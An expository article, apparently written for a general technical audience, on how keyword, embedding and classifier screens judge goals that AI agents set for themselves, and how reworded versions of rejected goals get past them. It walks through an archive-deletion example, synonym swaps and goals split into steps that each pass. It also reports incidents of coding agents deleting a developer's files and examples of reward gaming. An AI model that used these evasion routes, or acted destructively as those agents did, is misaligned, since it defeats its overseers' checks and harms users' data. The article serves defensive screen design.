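# How well keyword, embedding and classifier filters catch reworded goals that an AI agent sets for itself

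## How agents write their own goals, and where a screen sits

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that works in steps. At each step it takes in information about its surroundings, chooses an action such as opening a file or running code, and observes the result. Usually a person supplies the task, but some agents also write tasks for themselves, in plain sentences or in code, and then carry them out. A goal that an agent writes itself, rather than getting it from a person, is a self-proposed goal, and the model (or the part of the agent) that writes it is the proposer.

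An agent can write goals faster than anyone can read them, so the people who run it have reason to use a screen, an automatic test that accepts or rejects each proposed goal before the agent pursues it. The simplest screen is a keyword list, which rejects a goal if it contains certain words or text patterns. A similarity threshold uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings tend to lie close together. The screen rejects a new goal that lies too close to a known bad one. A classifier is a model trained to label texts, for instance as safe or unsafe. A general language model can also act as a judge if someone gives it written rules and asks whether the goal breaks them.

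Keyword, embedding and classifier screens all work on the wording of a goal, and the same goal can be worded in many ways. After a rejection, the agent may state the same goal in different words. That counts as a rewording whether or not it was meant to get past the screen. A screen's usefulness depends on how often it catches rewordings and how many harmless goals it blocks because they look similar to prohibited ones.

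### The loop

Agents that set their own goals are older than today's language models. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) called them "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "end", in their survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. They defined a goal as g = (z, R), where z is a compact representation of the goal and R is a function that measures how far the agent has achieved it. For the goal "slice a yellow potato", z could be that sentence or an embedding of it, and R could be a check on whether the kitchen now contains a sliced yellow potato. A screen on wording checks only z, and two sentences can differ in every word but have the same R.

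In most earlier systems, engineers fixed the set of possible goals in advance, but language models removed that limit. Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, put an agent in a simulated kitchen that it perceived and acted on entirely through text. After the agent had practiced simple goals for a period, ChatGPT wrote its goals. ChatGPT received a record of the previous attempt and a list of up to 60 goals the agent had already reached, and it combined two to four of them into a new goal. It also judged success. After each attempt it described what the agent had just achieved in up to ten phrases, and it used synonyms freely even though nobody was trying to get anything past a filter.

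With a screen added, the loop runs as follows.

1. The agent observes. It reads its files, its notes from earlier runs and any message from a user.
2. The proposer writes a goal.
3. The screen reads the goal and returns a verdict.
4. If the verdict is "accept", the agent pursues the goal. If it is "reject", the agent drops the goal, and the system may or may not record the rejection and hand back a reason.
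5. The proposer writes another goal, which goes to the screen in its turn.

The second half of step 4 strongly affects what the agent proposes next. A proposer that receives the reason for a rejection can write a new goal that addresses it. If it receives only a refusal, it has to guess what was wrong. If the system keeps no record at all, the next goal comes from the same model in the same surroundings and may well be the old goal slightly reworded. Each further attempt also gives an imperfect screen another chance to make a mistake.

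The screen can also treat goals differently. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), a design for personal agents, lets an agent adopt its own subgoal automatically only if the subgoal stays within the limits of its existing goals, adds no permissions, has measurable success criteria, has a limit on time or budget, and is reversible. The owner must approve changes to such things as the agent's mission, its privacy policy or its impact on the outside world. Most of the conditions for automatic adoption concern what the goal would do, and reversibility in particular is hard to judge from the goal's wording.

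### Two working systems

*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) describes an agent built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with tools to list, read and write files and an added step in which it writes its own task. Each run starts with the user's message, if there is one. The agent then writes a task, or changes or replaces one the user supplied, so a self-proposed goal can begin as a user's instruction. It plans, runs code and observes the output, repeating these steps as needed, then saves a summary to a file as long-term memory. The message history is wiped before the next run, but any files the agent has written remain.

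None of these seven steps includes a screen. One could be added before any work begins, because the agent writes the task between fixed markers and a program can extract it.

The agent solved its own tasks very well but had trouble choosing them. Left unsupervised over several runs, it built a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker and several checkers for perfect and square numbers, all common exercises in training data. Sometimes it did not record that it had finished a task, or recorded the result without the task, and so proposed the same task again in the next run. Its tasks varied most when the researchers encouraged it to store the task, action and outcome together. When a user asked for more novel tasks, the agent adjusted its next proposal sensibly, but it did not record the feedback, so the change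 did not last.

These are qualitative observations on one small model, without rates. They still matter for designing a screen, because a rejection is a kind of feedback, which an agent like this one would also lose. It would then propose the rejected goal again, even without any pressure to evade the screen. There is some evidence that larger models also keep to a narrow range of goals. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a game where the player chooses which of six potions to learn to brew. The people explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either kept exploiting one solution or performed surprisingly poorly, with little variation between runs of the same model. However, the models were choosing goals from a menu, which is easier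 to study than writing them freely.

The second system writes its goals as code. Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, describe a Google DeepMind framework for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The function that computes the reward is in effect the goal, and language models write it in two stages. First, a model acting as Planner reviews the existing goals and the behaviors trained on them, and writes a directive in words, such as "Smooth Retro Runner: High-Speed Coordinated Backward Gallop" for a simulated running animal. Then a model acting as Mutator turns the directive into a short Python program that returns a reward for each step.

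This framework tests each proposal before the agent pursues it. It checks the program's syntax and runs it once in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a faulty program can do no damage. If the program fails, the framework rejects it and calls the Mutator again, up to three more times. After four failures, it discards the slot and moves on.

This test establishes only that the program runs, not that the goal is safe. A later selection step checks whether the goal is learnable. It keeps a goal only if the behavior trained on it scores higher on that goal than random action and every other behavior in the population. Neither step checks whether anyone would want the goal pursued. One of the goals that emerged, *The Downward Stroller*, rewards a cart for moving along its track with its pole hanging straight down, which counts as failure in the standard version of the task. Such a surprise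 is welcome in a simulation, but for use outside simulation, Bolouri and colleagues call for restricted permissions, independent evaluation, human approval before deployment and reliable ways to halt and roll back.

Habitats also shows that reward programs with different text can train much the same behavior. The Mutator receives a list of recent programs and an instruction not to duplicate them, but this does not guarantee new behavior. Bolouri and colleagues therefore measure variety by scoring every trained behavior under every reward. In one run, a behavior trained on a goal called *The Composite Arithmetic Solver* did better on four other goals than the behaviors trained specifically for them, although those goals had different names and code.

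Some systems screen goals for content. AutoRT, which writes tasks for robots, has a language model check them against written rules. Absolute Zero, which trains a model on coding problems the model writes itself, rejects programs that contain certain words.

### What agents do when nobody gives them a task

Both systems above ask the agent for goals, and the evidence on whether agents set goals unasked is mixed. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six leading models of the time, three runs each, and told them they had no task and could do what they wanted. Each agent had a memory store and a way to message the operator, and each run lasted ten cycles. In seven of the 18 runs, the agent set up a project and worked on it. One of OpenAI's o3 agents began with ant colonies, invented a variant of a search algorithm and wrote a simulation to test it. In four runs the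 agent experimented on its own thinking, and in seven it philosophized about its own nature. The choice depended heavily on the model: all six runs of GPT-5 and o3 were projects, and all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 were philosophy. No agent asked for more capabilities, though having only memory and messages left little scope for a harmful goal. Szeider's system also contained an embedding comparison that notified the agent when its reflections grew too similar from cycle to cycle, but it was only advisory and rarely fired in runs this short.

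*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026), a much larger study, found far less initiative. It placed ten models, mostly small or older ones, in folders of realistic public-service records. In 1,800 runs with open-ended prompts such as "Do what you want.", 18.7% produced a file or a self-chosen task, while 80.3% wrote nothing and continued until the limit. In 32.4% of runs, the agent said it needed an instruction. The share of runs that produced something ranged from zero for one model to 90% for another, whose files were mostly boilerplate. The results may differ partly because Szeider's study instructed the agent to "proactively choose what to explore". For now, then, most of the self-proposed goals that a screen checks will probably come from systems built to generate them.

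### Counting a screen's mistakes

A screen can go wrong in two ways. A miss is a bad goal that it accepts (statisticians call this a false negative), and a false alarm is an acceptable goal that it rejects (a false positive). Suppose a proposer writes 100 goals, 20 of them bad, and the screen gives these verdicts:

| | Screen rejects | Screen accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bad goals | 16 | 4 (misses) |
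| 80 acceptable goals | 8 (false alarms) | 72 |

Recall is the share of bad goals that the screen rejects: 16/20, or 0.80. Precision is the share of its rejections that were right: 16/(16 + 8), or 0.67. A screen that rejects everything has perfect recall and is useless, and one that rejects a single blatant case has perfect precision and is no better. For that reason researchers often report F1, which combines the two and is high only when both are:

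F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73.

F1 weighs misses and false alarms equally, but an operator who cannot recover deleted files will care more about misses. Precision also depends on how common bad goals are. If the same screen, with the same error rates, checks 1,000 goals of which 20 are bad, it still catches 16, but it also wrongly flags a tenth of the 980 acceptable goals, or 98. Precision drops to 0.14 and F1 to 0.24. Test sets often contain a large share of bad examples, so a screen can look much more precise in a published evaluation than it will be in use.

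### A rejected deletion

In a hypothetical case, an agent looks after a workspace whose archive consists of old project files. The disk is filling up, so the agent proposes G0, "Delete the old project files to free disk space". The operator rejects G0 because the files may be needed. The agent then makes five more proposals.

| Goal | Wording | Relation to G0 | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Clear out stale archive material so there is more room | Rewording | Reject |
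| G2 | Halve the size of the archive | Vaguer | Depends on the means |
| G3 | List the old project files and the disk space they use | Harmless | Accept |
| G4 | Never delete old project files to free disk space | Opposite | Accept |
| G5 | Compress the old project files to free disk space | Honest revision | Accept, if nothing is lost |

The worry behind the rejection is realistic. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who asked a coding agent to rebuild a test copy of some software and leave the working files alone. The old copy contained folders that were pointers to the live files, and the agent's cleanup followed them and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports a similar accident, in which the cleanup step of a test wiped the developer's own data. Neither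 agent had set itself the goal of deleting anything important. A screen that checked only the assigned task would have had little reason to flag either case.

Among the five proposals, sharing more words with G0 does not mean being closer to it in meaning. G4 and G5 each keep eight of G0's nine words, and G3 keeps six. G1 keeps none, yet it is the only one that plainly deserves the same rejection. A screen based on shared words would stop the prohibition and the honest revision long before it stopped G1, the rewording.

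G2 is hard to screen for a different reason. The agent could halve the archive by compressing it or by deleting half the files, and the goal doesn't specify which. A screen that has to answer yes or no will sometimes be wrong about G2, however accurately it interprets the wording, unless it can ask the agent which method it plans to use.

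## When two wordings state the same goal

A filter misses a rewording only if the new text states the same goal as the rejected one. Two texts can state the same goal in three senses. They can match character for character. They can have the same meaning, so that each entails the other. Or they can have the same aim, so that both rank the possible outcomes in the same order.

### String, meaning and aim

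Checking whether two wordings are identical strings is easy but almost useless for deciding whether they state the same goal. Dropping "the" from G0, "Delete the old project files to free disk space", changes the string but not the goal. Identical strings can also state different goals, since "Empty the archive" covers one set of files today and another next month.

*A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods* (Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis, 2009) treats two texts as paraphrases, with the same meaning, if each entails the other. It counts one text as entailing another if a person who reads and trusts the first would most likely infer that the second is also true. A goal is an instruction, so it is neither true nor false, but the definition still works on the reports an agent could truthfully make after carrying it out. "I deleted the old project files" entails "I deleted some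 files", but the second doesn't entail the first, so the instructions behind those reports are different goals.

People use the word "paraphrase" more loosely than this. Gold, Kovatchev and Zesch (2019), in *Annotating and analyzing the interactions between meaning relations*, labeled 520 sentence pairs and found that the expected link between paraphrase and two-way entailment did not hold. *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) describes a corpus in which 64% of the pairs that annotators called paraphrases had entailment in both directions, 28% in only one, and 8% in neither. In one pair with no entailment, the first sentence was about getting something and the second about having a higher chance of getting it. A screen that required strict entailment would count "Delete the files" and "Schedule the files for deletion" as different goals, though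 an operator who rejected one would surely reject the other.

Entailment also depends on the surroundings. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) reworded instructions for agents in a simulated household. For example, "Put a book in sidetable" became "put a novel in the end table". Not every book is a novel, but they chose wordings that refer to the same object in that particular room. They also wrote hints, such as "the sidetable is currently missing a book". This hint describes furniture and entails no instruction, but it has the same aim as the original instruction, because an agent that acts on it properly does exactly what that instruction required.

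In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) borrow from linguistics the distinction between the form of an expression and its meaning. One candidate for a goal's meaning, they suggest, is the order in which it ranks policies, which are rules for choosing actions. On this account, two wordings state the same goal if they rank policies in the same order. Abel and Ho give "eat out less" and "cook at home more" as goals with roughly the same ranking. Neither entails the other; for example, a person can eat out less by skipping dinner. The wording still makes a practical difference, because it is easier to plan one dish than to think of every restaurant to avoid.

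### Goals written as reward functions

For agents whose goals are reward functions, as in the Habitats framework, "goal" has an exact definition. When an agent in state s takes action a and reaches state s′, it receives a numerical reward R(s, a, s′). A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total discounted reward.

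Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that two kinds of change leave the best policy as it was. One is to multiply every reward by the same positive number (adding a constant is harmless too). The other is potential-based shaping: give each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to each step the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, combine the two into a definition. Reward functions A and B are equivalent if, for some λ > 0 and some Φ,

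R_B(s, a, s′) = λR_A(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged because the added rewards cancel. Along any path, the potential of each intermediate state is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so after T steps only γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0) remains. On an endless path with discounting, the first term shrinks to zero, and the second depends only on where the agent started, which no policy can change. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, any other change to the reward may alter which policy is best.

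Klassen's lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give an example of a bicycle that moves forward or back along a row of four positions. Each move between positions loses 1 point, and the move from the fourth position to the goal earns 100, with no discounting. Riding straight to the goal takes three moves between positions and the final one, for a total of 97. Going back one position on the way and then forward again adds two moves and lowers the total to 95.

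Suppose the designer adds 3 points for every forward move. The direct ride scores 3 × 2 + 100 = 106. The detour adds one forward move (+2) and one backward move (−1), for 107. Every further detour adds another point, so the best policy is to keep detouring and never arrive. Suppose instead that the four positions have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal has potential 9. A forward move still gains 3, but a backward move now loses 3.

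| Reward | Straight to the goal | With one detour | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97 | 95 | Ride straight |
| 3 points added for each forward move | 106 | 107 | Go back and forth forever |
| Potentials 0, 3, 6, 9 and 9 | 106 | 104 | Ride straight |

With potentials, every route to the goal gains exactly 9 points (the goal's potential minus the start's), so their ranking stays the same. Klassen cites a real case of the mistake with the bonus, a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist, rewarded for riding towards its goal but not punished for riding away, circled its starting point. An agent rewarded for each gigabyte it frees, with no penalty for each gigabyte it fills, could do the same by writing junk files and deleting them. The two modified rewards differ only on backward moves, and a direct ride scores 106 under both, so glancing at the code or watching one good run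 would not show that they are different goals.

### Distances between aims

Two different goals can also lead to the same behavior in one environment. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers A to B to C, and an agent has learned to prefer A to C to B. Both choose A when it is available, but when it isn't, the agent chooses C, the user's least favorite. In the workspace, A could be compressing the archive, B leaving it alone and C deleting it. The agent would look safe while the compression tool worked, but would delete the archive if the tool failed.

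To compare reward functions without training an agent on each, Gleave and colleagues devised a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first puts each reward into a canonical form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. Any potential that shaping added to one term drops out against another, so all shaped versions of a reward have the same canonical form. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between two canonical forms over a sample of steps and converts it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). Equivalent rewards are at distance 0, and the greatest possible distance is 1. A small distance also limits how much an agent can lose, by the measure of one reward, when it follows the best policy for the other.

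Later distances take more account of the environment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC includes steps that can never happen, on which a learned reward may be badly off. It introduces DARD, a distance that uses how the environment responds to actions. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) went further, with a family of distances that are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies alike. In randomly generated environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance.

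A STARC distance depends on the environment, so two reward functions can encode the same goal in one environment and different goals in another. The distance can also be hard to estimate. In a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues compared a reward with a shaped version of itself. The true distance was 0, but the estimate was about 0.9. The estimate for the exactly opposite reward was about 1.7. These estimates were in the right order, which is enough for ranking candidates, but a filter with a fixed cutoff also needs accurate values.

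A more basic obstacle for goals in plain sentences is that nobody has written down the reward. Watching the agent does not fully determine it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) notes that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data. Some goals also have no reward function of the usual kind, in which the reward depends only on the latest step. Abel and Ho cite a proof that in any finite environment, some ways of dividing policies into acceptable and unacceptable have no such reward. The mathematics therefore gives "same aim" a precise meaning for sentences but doesn't provide a way to compute it.

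### The standards applied to the archive

None of the five proposals that followed G0 is the same string as G0. The other two standards divide the proposals differently, and sameness of aim can divide them in two ways, depending on which facts about an outcome count.

| Goal | Same meaning as G0? | Same aim, if only free space counts? | Same aim, if the survival of the files counts too? |
|---|---|---|---|
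| G1: clear out stale archive material | Yes, in this workspace | Yes | Yes |
| G2: halve the archive | No | Roughly | Depends on the means |
| G3: list the files and their sizes | No | No | No |
| G4: never delete the files | No, it is the opposite | No | No |
| G5: compress the files | No | Yes | No |

G1 means the same as G0 only because this archive consists of old project files. In another workspace, "stale archive material" might be cached web pages, and G1 would be acceptable.

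The last two columns differ because of the purpose clause in G0, "to free disk space". If we compare outcomes only by the number of free gigabytes, deleting the files and compressing them are two ways to achieve the same aim, so G0 and G5 state the same goal. If we also compare outcomes by whether anyone can still open the files, G0 and G5 are different goals. Neither comparison is more correct in general, but the operator rejected G0 because somebody may need the files, so here the comparison has to include whether they survive.

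Even then, it is unclear whether G2 states the same goal as G0, because G2 doesn't specify a method. If the archive holds video, which is usually compressed already, deletion may be the only way to free much space, and G2 is then in practice the same goal as G0. Whether the two goals match therefore depends on what is on the disk as well as on the method the agent chooses.

### One act, several descriptions

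Philosophers of action have discussed a version of this problem. In *Intention* (1963), Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man working a pump. He is moving his arm, pumping water, replenishing a house's water supply and poisoning the people who live there. All these descriptions can be true of what he does, but he need not intend the act under every one of them. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Oedipus, who struck a person intentionally but, with the same blow, struck his father unintentionally.

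Donald Davidson explained the difference by the agent's reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), his early view was that giving the intention behind an act means redescribing the act in terms of a "primary reason". A primary reason is a favorable attitude toward some kind of action, together with a belief that this action is of that kind. If the man at the pump wants to earn his wage and believes that pumping will earn it, he pumps with the intention of earning it.

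A self-proposed goal likewise gives only one description of what the agent will do. "Free disk space", "tidy the archive" and "destroy the only copy of last year's accounts" can all be true of the same command. The coding agent in the TechRadar story was cleaning up and destroying live files in the same act. An act can have several true descriptions whether or not a language model has intentions in the philosophers' sense. A filter that screens wording checks only the description the agent wrote, and the operator may object to a different one.

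A harmless goal can also involve deletion. Many compression programs remove the original file after writing the compressed one, so an agent pursuing G5 can truthfully be described as deleting the old project files, even though nothing is lost. A filter that flags a goal whenever some true description of it contains the word "delete" would flag G5 for this harmless step.

A screen should reject a goal that would destroy the files, even if only as a side effect. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version of the pump example, a man is paid to fill the cistern and keeps pumping after he realizes that the water contains poison. The entry argues that he poisons the household intentionally, although he neither intended nor wanted the harm. The distinction between aiming at harm and merely causing it may be important for assigning blame, but it matters little to an operator who wants to keep the files.

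### Rewording and honest revision

A proposer can reword a goal that has just been rejected, but it can also change the goal in other ways. It can propose a broader goal, such as "Delete everything in the workspace that nobody has opened this year", which contains all of G0 and whatever was wrong with it. It can propose a narrower one, such as "Delete the project files from before 2015", which contains part of G0 and perhaps part of the fault. It can propose a step towards the old goal, such as G3, the list of files and sizes, which is as useful for choosing what to delete as it is for an audit. Or it can make an honest revision that addresses the reason for the rejection.

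Entailment cannot pick out the honest revision, because a broader goal, a narrower goal and an honest revision all fail to be paraphrases of G0. A better test is whether the change addresses the reason for the rejection. One states that reason as a condition on outcomes, such as "anyone who needs the files can still open them", and checks whether it would hold however the agent might plausibly carry out the new goal. G5 passes if the compression is lossless. G1 fails because its rewording doesn't change the outcome.

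Research on automated decisions about people draws the same distinction. In an example from *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), someone refused a loan by a bank's model can pay off debts or open dummy credit card accounts to raise their score. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish acceptance, where the model's decision is reversed, from improvement, where the real condition behind the decision changes. They want advice to rejected applicants to aim at improvement. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) proves that successfully encouraging improvement requires solving a causal inference problem. The parallel for goals is fairly close, because knowing whether a revision is honest requires knowing what would have caused the harm. In the archive example, the cause is the loss of the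 only copy, not the use of a delete command.

American patent law has a similar test for a company that loses a case and then alters its product. According to the law firm Finnegan's account of the TiVo opinion, the court considers whether the company has significantly modified or removed the particular elements that infringed the patent. Cosmetic changes elsewhere do not help. If the change is significant, contempt of court is the wrong proceeding, whether or not the new product infringes. Similarly, a goal revised to fix the problem that got the old one rejected should be reviewed as a new goal, not accepted automatically, because it may have other faults. For example, "Upload the old project files to a public server and remove them from the disk" preserves the files but also publishes them.

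The test is hard to apply in several situations, most obviously when the operator or the screen gave no reason for rejecting a goal. They might have rejected G0 because someone may need the files, because the agent must not alter the archive at all, or because managing disk space is not the agent's job. G5 is acceptable under the first reason but not under the other two. G3 is acceptable under the first two, since listing files alters nothing, but probably not under the third. A person can guess which reason is most likely, but the record contains nothing to check the guess against.

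The test works only if the stated reason for rejecting G0 is about what would happen if the agent pursued it. If a keyword list rejects G0 "because it contains the word delete", G1 can satisfy that objection by leaving the word out, even if pursuing it would have the same result.

Circumstances also change. Once the operator has put a verified backup on another machine, the original reason no longer applies, and G0 may be acceptable with its wording unchanged.

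Steps towards a rejected goal are harder to judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes preparing to do something, such as buying flour and eggs, from beginning to do it, such as turning on the oven a week later, and notes that the distinction may matter in ethics and criminal law. Listing the files (G3) is preparation. Judged alone, it violates no condition on outcomes, and most agents that list files do nothing worse afterwards. But an agent could propose listing the files, then moving them to a temporary folder, then a routine emptying of temporary folders, and each goal would pass on its own. The reason for rejecting G0 applies to the whole sequence, which a test on one goal at a time cannot assess.

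### Labeling test data

Measuring how often a screen misses rewordings requires labeled examples, and each example needs more than a pair of sentences and a yes or no. It also has to include the situation and the reason the original goal was rejected. Labelers have to judge separately whether the new goal is the same as the old one and whether the screen should reject it. The broader goal about everything in the workspace is a different goal, but the screen should still reject it. If labelers merge the two judgments, they will either wrongly count this broader goal as a rewording or teach the screen to accept it.

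Labelers will still disagree. *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024), a study of paraphrase in news interviews, notes that labelers often disagree about paraphrase even with extensive manuals, and says that some pairs probably have no clear right answer. For *PARAPHRASUS* (2024), a specialist in semantics and a student independently judged pairs of highly similar sentences. Their answers agreed only moderately with the rule that a pair with the top similarity score is a paraphrase. They sometimes both rejected a pair with the top score or both accepted one with a lower score.

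Annotators seem to disagree partly because they consistently apply different standards. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) includes profiles of individual annotators that a language model wrote from their judgments of question pairs. One annotator gives much lower scores when the object or condition differs, even if the questions are related. Another is satisfied if the general subject, key phrase and intent match, and ignores minor qualifiers. For goals an agent sets for itself, a minor qualifier can be all that separates two different goals, as in "delete the files" and "delete the files after backing them up".

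High agreement figures can hide this. In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025), two annotators judged whether reworded prompts kept the original intent, and said yes for 95% and 91% of them. At least one said yes for 98.5%, so both saw a change of intent in only 1.5% of cases. At least one saw a change in 12.5%, and both did in about one in eight of those cases. Nearly all the agreement came from easy pairs, but a filter's test set should include hard ones.

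Written rules help in deciding whether two wordings state the same goal. Mughal, Fatima and Bilal (2026), in *Deja Vu at Scale*, looked for duplicate steps in software tests written as plain sentences. They labeled 1,020 pairs by ten rules in a fixed order. For instance, steps that differ only by synonyms are duplicates, but steps are not duplicates if they differ in polarity (does or does not) or if one does something and the other checks it. They recorded the rule behind each label so that others can audit it. All three separately labeled 60 pairs and agreed on 53. They were applying their own rules to a narrow kind of text, and outsiders would probably do somewhat worse. Still, the rules on polarity and on doing versus checking would immediately settle G4 and G3.

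The alternative is to discard doubtful pairs. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, used three language models to check reworded goals for robots, and discarded a rewording if any of the three flagged a change of meaning. The discarded rewordings included "amber block" for "orange block" and "drop the apple" for "place the apple". In a sample of 210 rewordings, at least one of two people objected to 25. The models flagged 24 of those, along with 17 to which neither person objected.

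That caution makes sense when testing whether a model gives the same score to clearly equivalent wordings. When testing a screen, it is a problem because it removes goals like G2, where one labeler assumes compression and another assumes deletion. The screen's miss rate would then be based only on clear cases like G1, even though both kinds occur in use. It is better to have more people label the disputed goals, keep every vote, and report the screen's results on those goals separately.

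## Keyword and pattern lists

A keyword filter checks whether a goal contains any text from a list written in advance. Suppose the operator who rejected G0, "Delete the old project files to free disk space", adds "delete" to the list. The filter will then reject G0 if it comes back unchanged. It will also reject G4, which forbids deleting the files, but accept G1, "Clear out stale archive material so there is more room", which would destroy them.

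### From exact match to word overlap

The simplest rule is exact match, where the screen splits the goal into words and looks each one up. Without the split, a search for "graph" would also match "paragraph". Exact match still treats "delete", "deleted" and "deletion" as three unrelated entries. Stemming fixes this by cutting each word down to a stem before the lookup, so that all three become "delet". Because stemming works by spelling rules, it can't link "delete" with "clear out", and it sometimes merges words with different meanings. The widely used Porter stemmer, for example, turns both "university" and "universe" into "univers".

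A regular expression describes a pattern of text instead of a fixed word. One pattern might require "delete", "remove" or "erase", followed later in the sentence by "file" or "archive". This pattern covers many sentences, but not G1. If the operator adds "clear out" to the verbs, the pattern catches G1, but it also catches "Clear out the print queue, then back up the archive". Even without that addition, it catches "Remove the spelling mistakes from the file of meeting notes". Common verbs take many objects, so adding one to prevent a miss often causes false alarms.

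Overlap scores do without a list of bad words and compare the whole new goal with the whole rejected one. The simplest is Jaccard overlap, the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

G0 has nine distinct words and G3, "List the old project files and the disk space they use", has ten. They share six (the, old, project, files, disk, space), so together they have 9 + 10 − 6 = 13 distinct words, and the score is 6/13.

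Jaccard overlap ignores word order. "Copy files from the archive to the backup" and "Copy files from the backup to the archive" score a perfect 1, although the second could overwrite new files with old ones. ROUGE-L, which researchers first used to grade automatic summaries, partly accounts for order. It finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has L words and the texts have m and n words, the usual balanced version of the score is 2L/(m + n). The two goals score 0.75, which is still high.

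| Goal | Shared words / distinct words | Jaccard | ROUGE-L | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1: clear out stale archive material | 0/19 | 0 | 0 | Reject |
| G2: halve the archive | 1/13 | 0.08 | 0.13 | Depends on the means |
| G3: list the files and their sizes | 6/13 | 0.46 | 0.60 | Accept |
| G4: never delete the files | 8/10 | 0.80 | 0.89 | Accept |
| G5: compress the files | 8/10 | 0.80 | 0.89 | Accept |

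Both scores rank the goals in the same reversed order as the raw word counts. A cutoff low enough to reject G1 rejects every possible goal, and a cutoff of 0.7 rejects only the prohibition and the honest revision. Ignoring common words such as "the" and "to", a standard refinement, makes the results slightly worse. G3 rises to 5/9, and some lists of ignored words include "never", which makes G4 identical to G0.

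These goals are illustrations and don't show how often overlap fails. An overlap score easily catches the many rewordings that keep most of the original words. It misses rewordings that use new words, and it wrongly flags harmless goals that reuse the original ones.

### Lists for tasks that models write

*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) used both keywords and word overlap to filter tasks that a model wrote. GPT-3 wrote instructions for its own training, starting from 175 tasks that people had written. At each step it saw eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two of its own, and wrote more. A new instruction joined the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction already there was below 0.7. The system also dropped instructions containing certain keywords, such as "image", "picture" and "graph", because a text-only model usually couldn't carry them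 out.

Both rules worked well enough for their purpose, which was to build a training set rather than to screen for safety. The process produced 52,445 instructions, and an expert who checked 200 of them found that 92% described a valid task. But if G0 were in the pool, the overlap rule would discard G4 and G5 as repeats and keep G1 as a new task. A few disguised repeats do almost no harm in a training set, but missing even one in a safety screen can lead to the loss of the archive.

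Word overlap is still a common measure of novelty. *REFINE-AF* (2025), a system for generating instructions, compares each new instruction with 175 seed instructions and records its highest ROUGE-L score. Some self-play systems, in which a model trains on problems it sets itself, penalize repeats using BLEU, a related score. A low score on any of these measures indicates different wording but is only weak evidence of a different task.

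*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of forbidden names for a more clearly protective purpose. They trained a model without any outside data by having it write short Python programs as puzzles and solve them, for instance by predicting a program's output. A proposed program is accepted only if it runs without errors and returns something, uses no forbidden Python modules (ready-made packages of code), and gives the same output when it runs again.

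The printed list of forbidden modules has 15 entries. Some could affect the machine, such as subprocess, which starts other programs. Others, such as random and datetime, are probably there because their results change from run to run, and each puzzle needs one right answer. The paper places the module check after a step that has already run the program once, so the list protects the machine only if the actual code applies it sooner. Zhao and colleagues recommend running the programs on an outside service for safer execution.

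The proposer also sees the list. Its instructions forbid the listed words "in any form, even in comments", and a proposal that fails the checks receives the lowest possible reward, −1. The model seems to use this guidance. In one printed example, it plans to avoid random and datetime operations so that its program will be deterministic. Taken literally, the rule also forbids a comment such as "process one item at a time", because "time" is on the list, but that false alarm loses only one puzzle.

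Showing a proposer the list of banned terms prevents wasted attempts. This carries little risk when the terms are module names, since a program can't import a module by a synonym. A list of ordinary verbs is riskier to show, because a proposer that loses reward for writing "delete" can recover it more easily by changing the verb than by changing the task.

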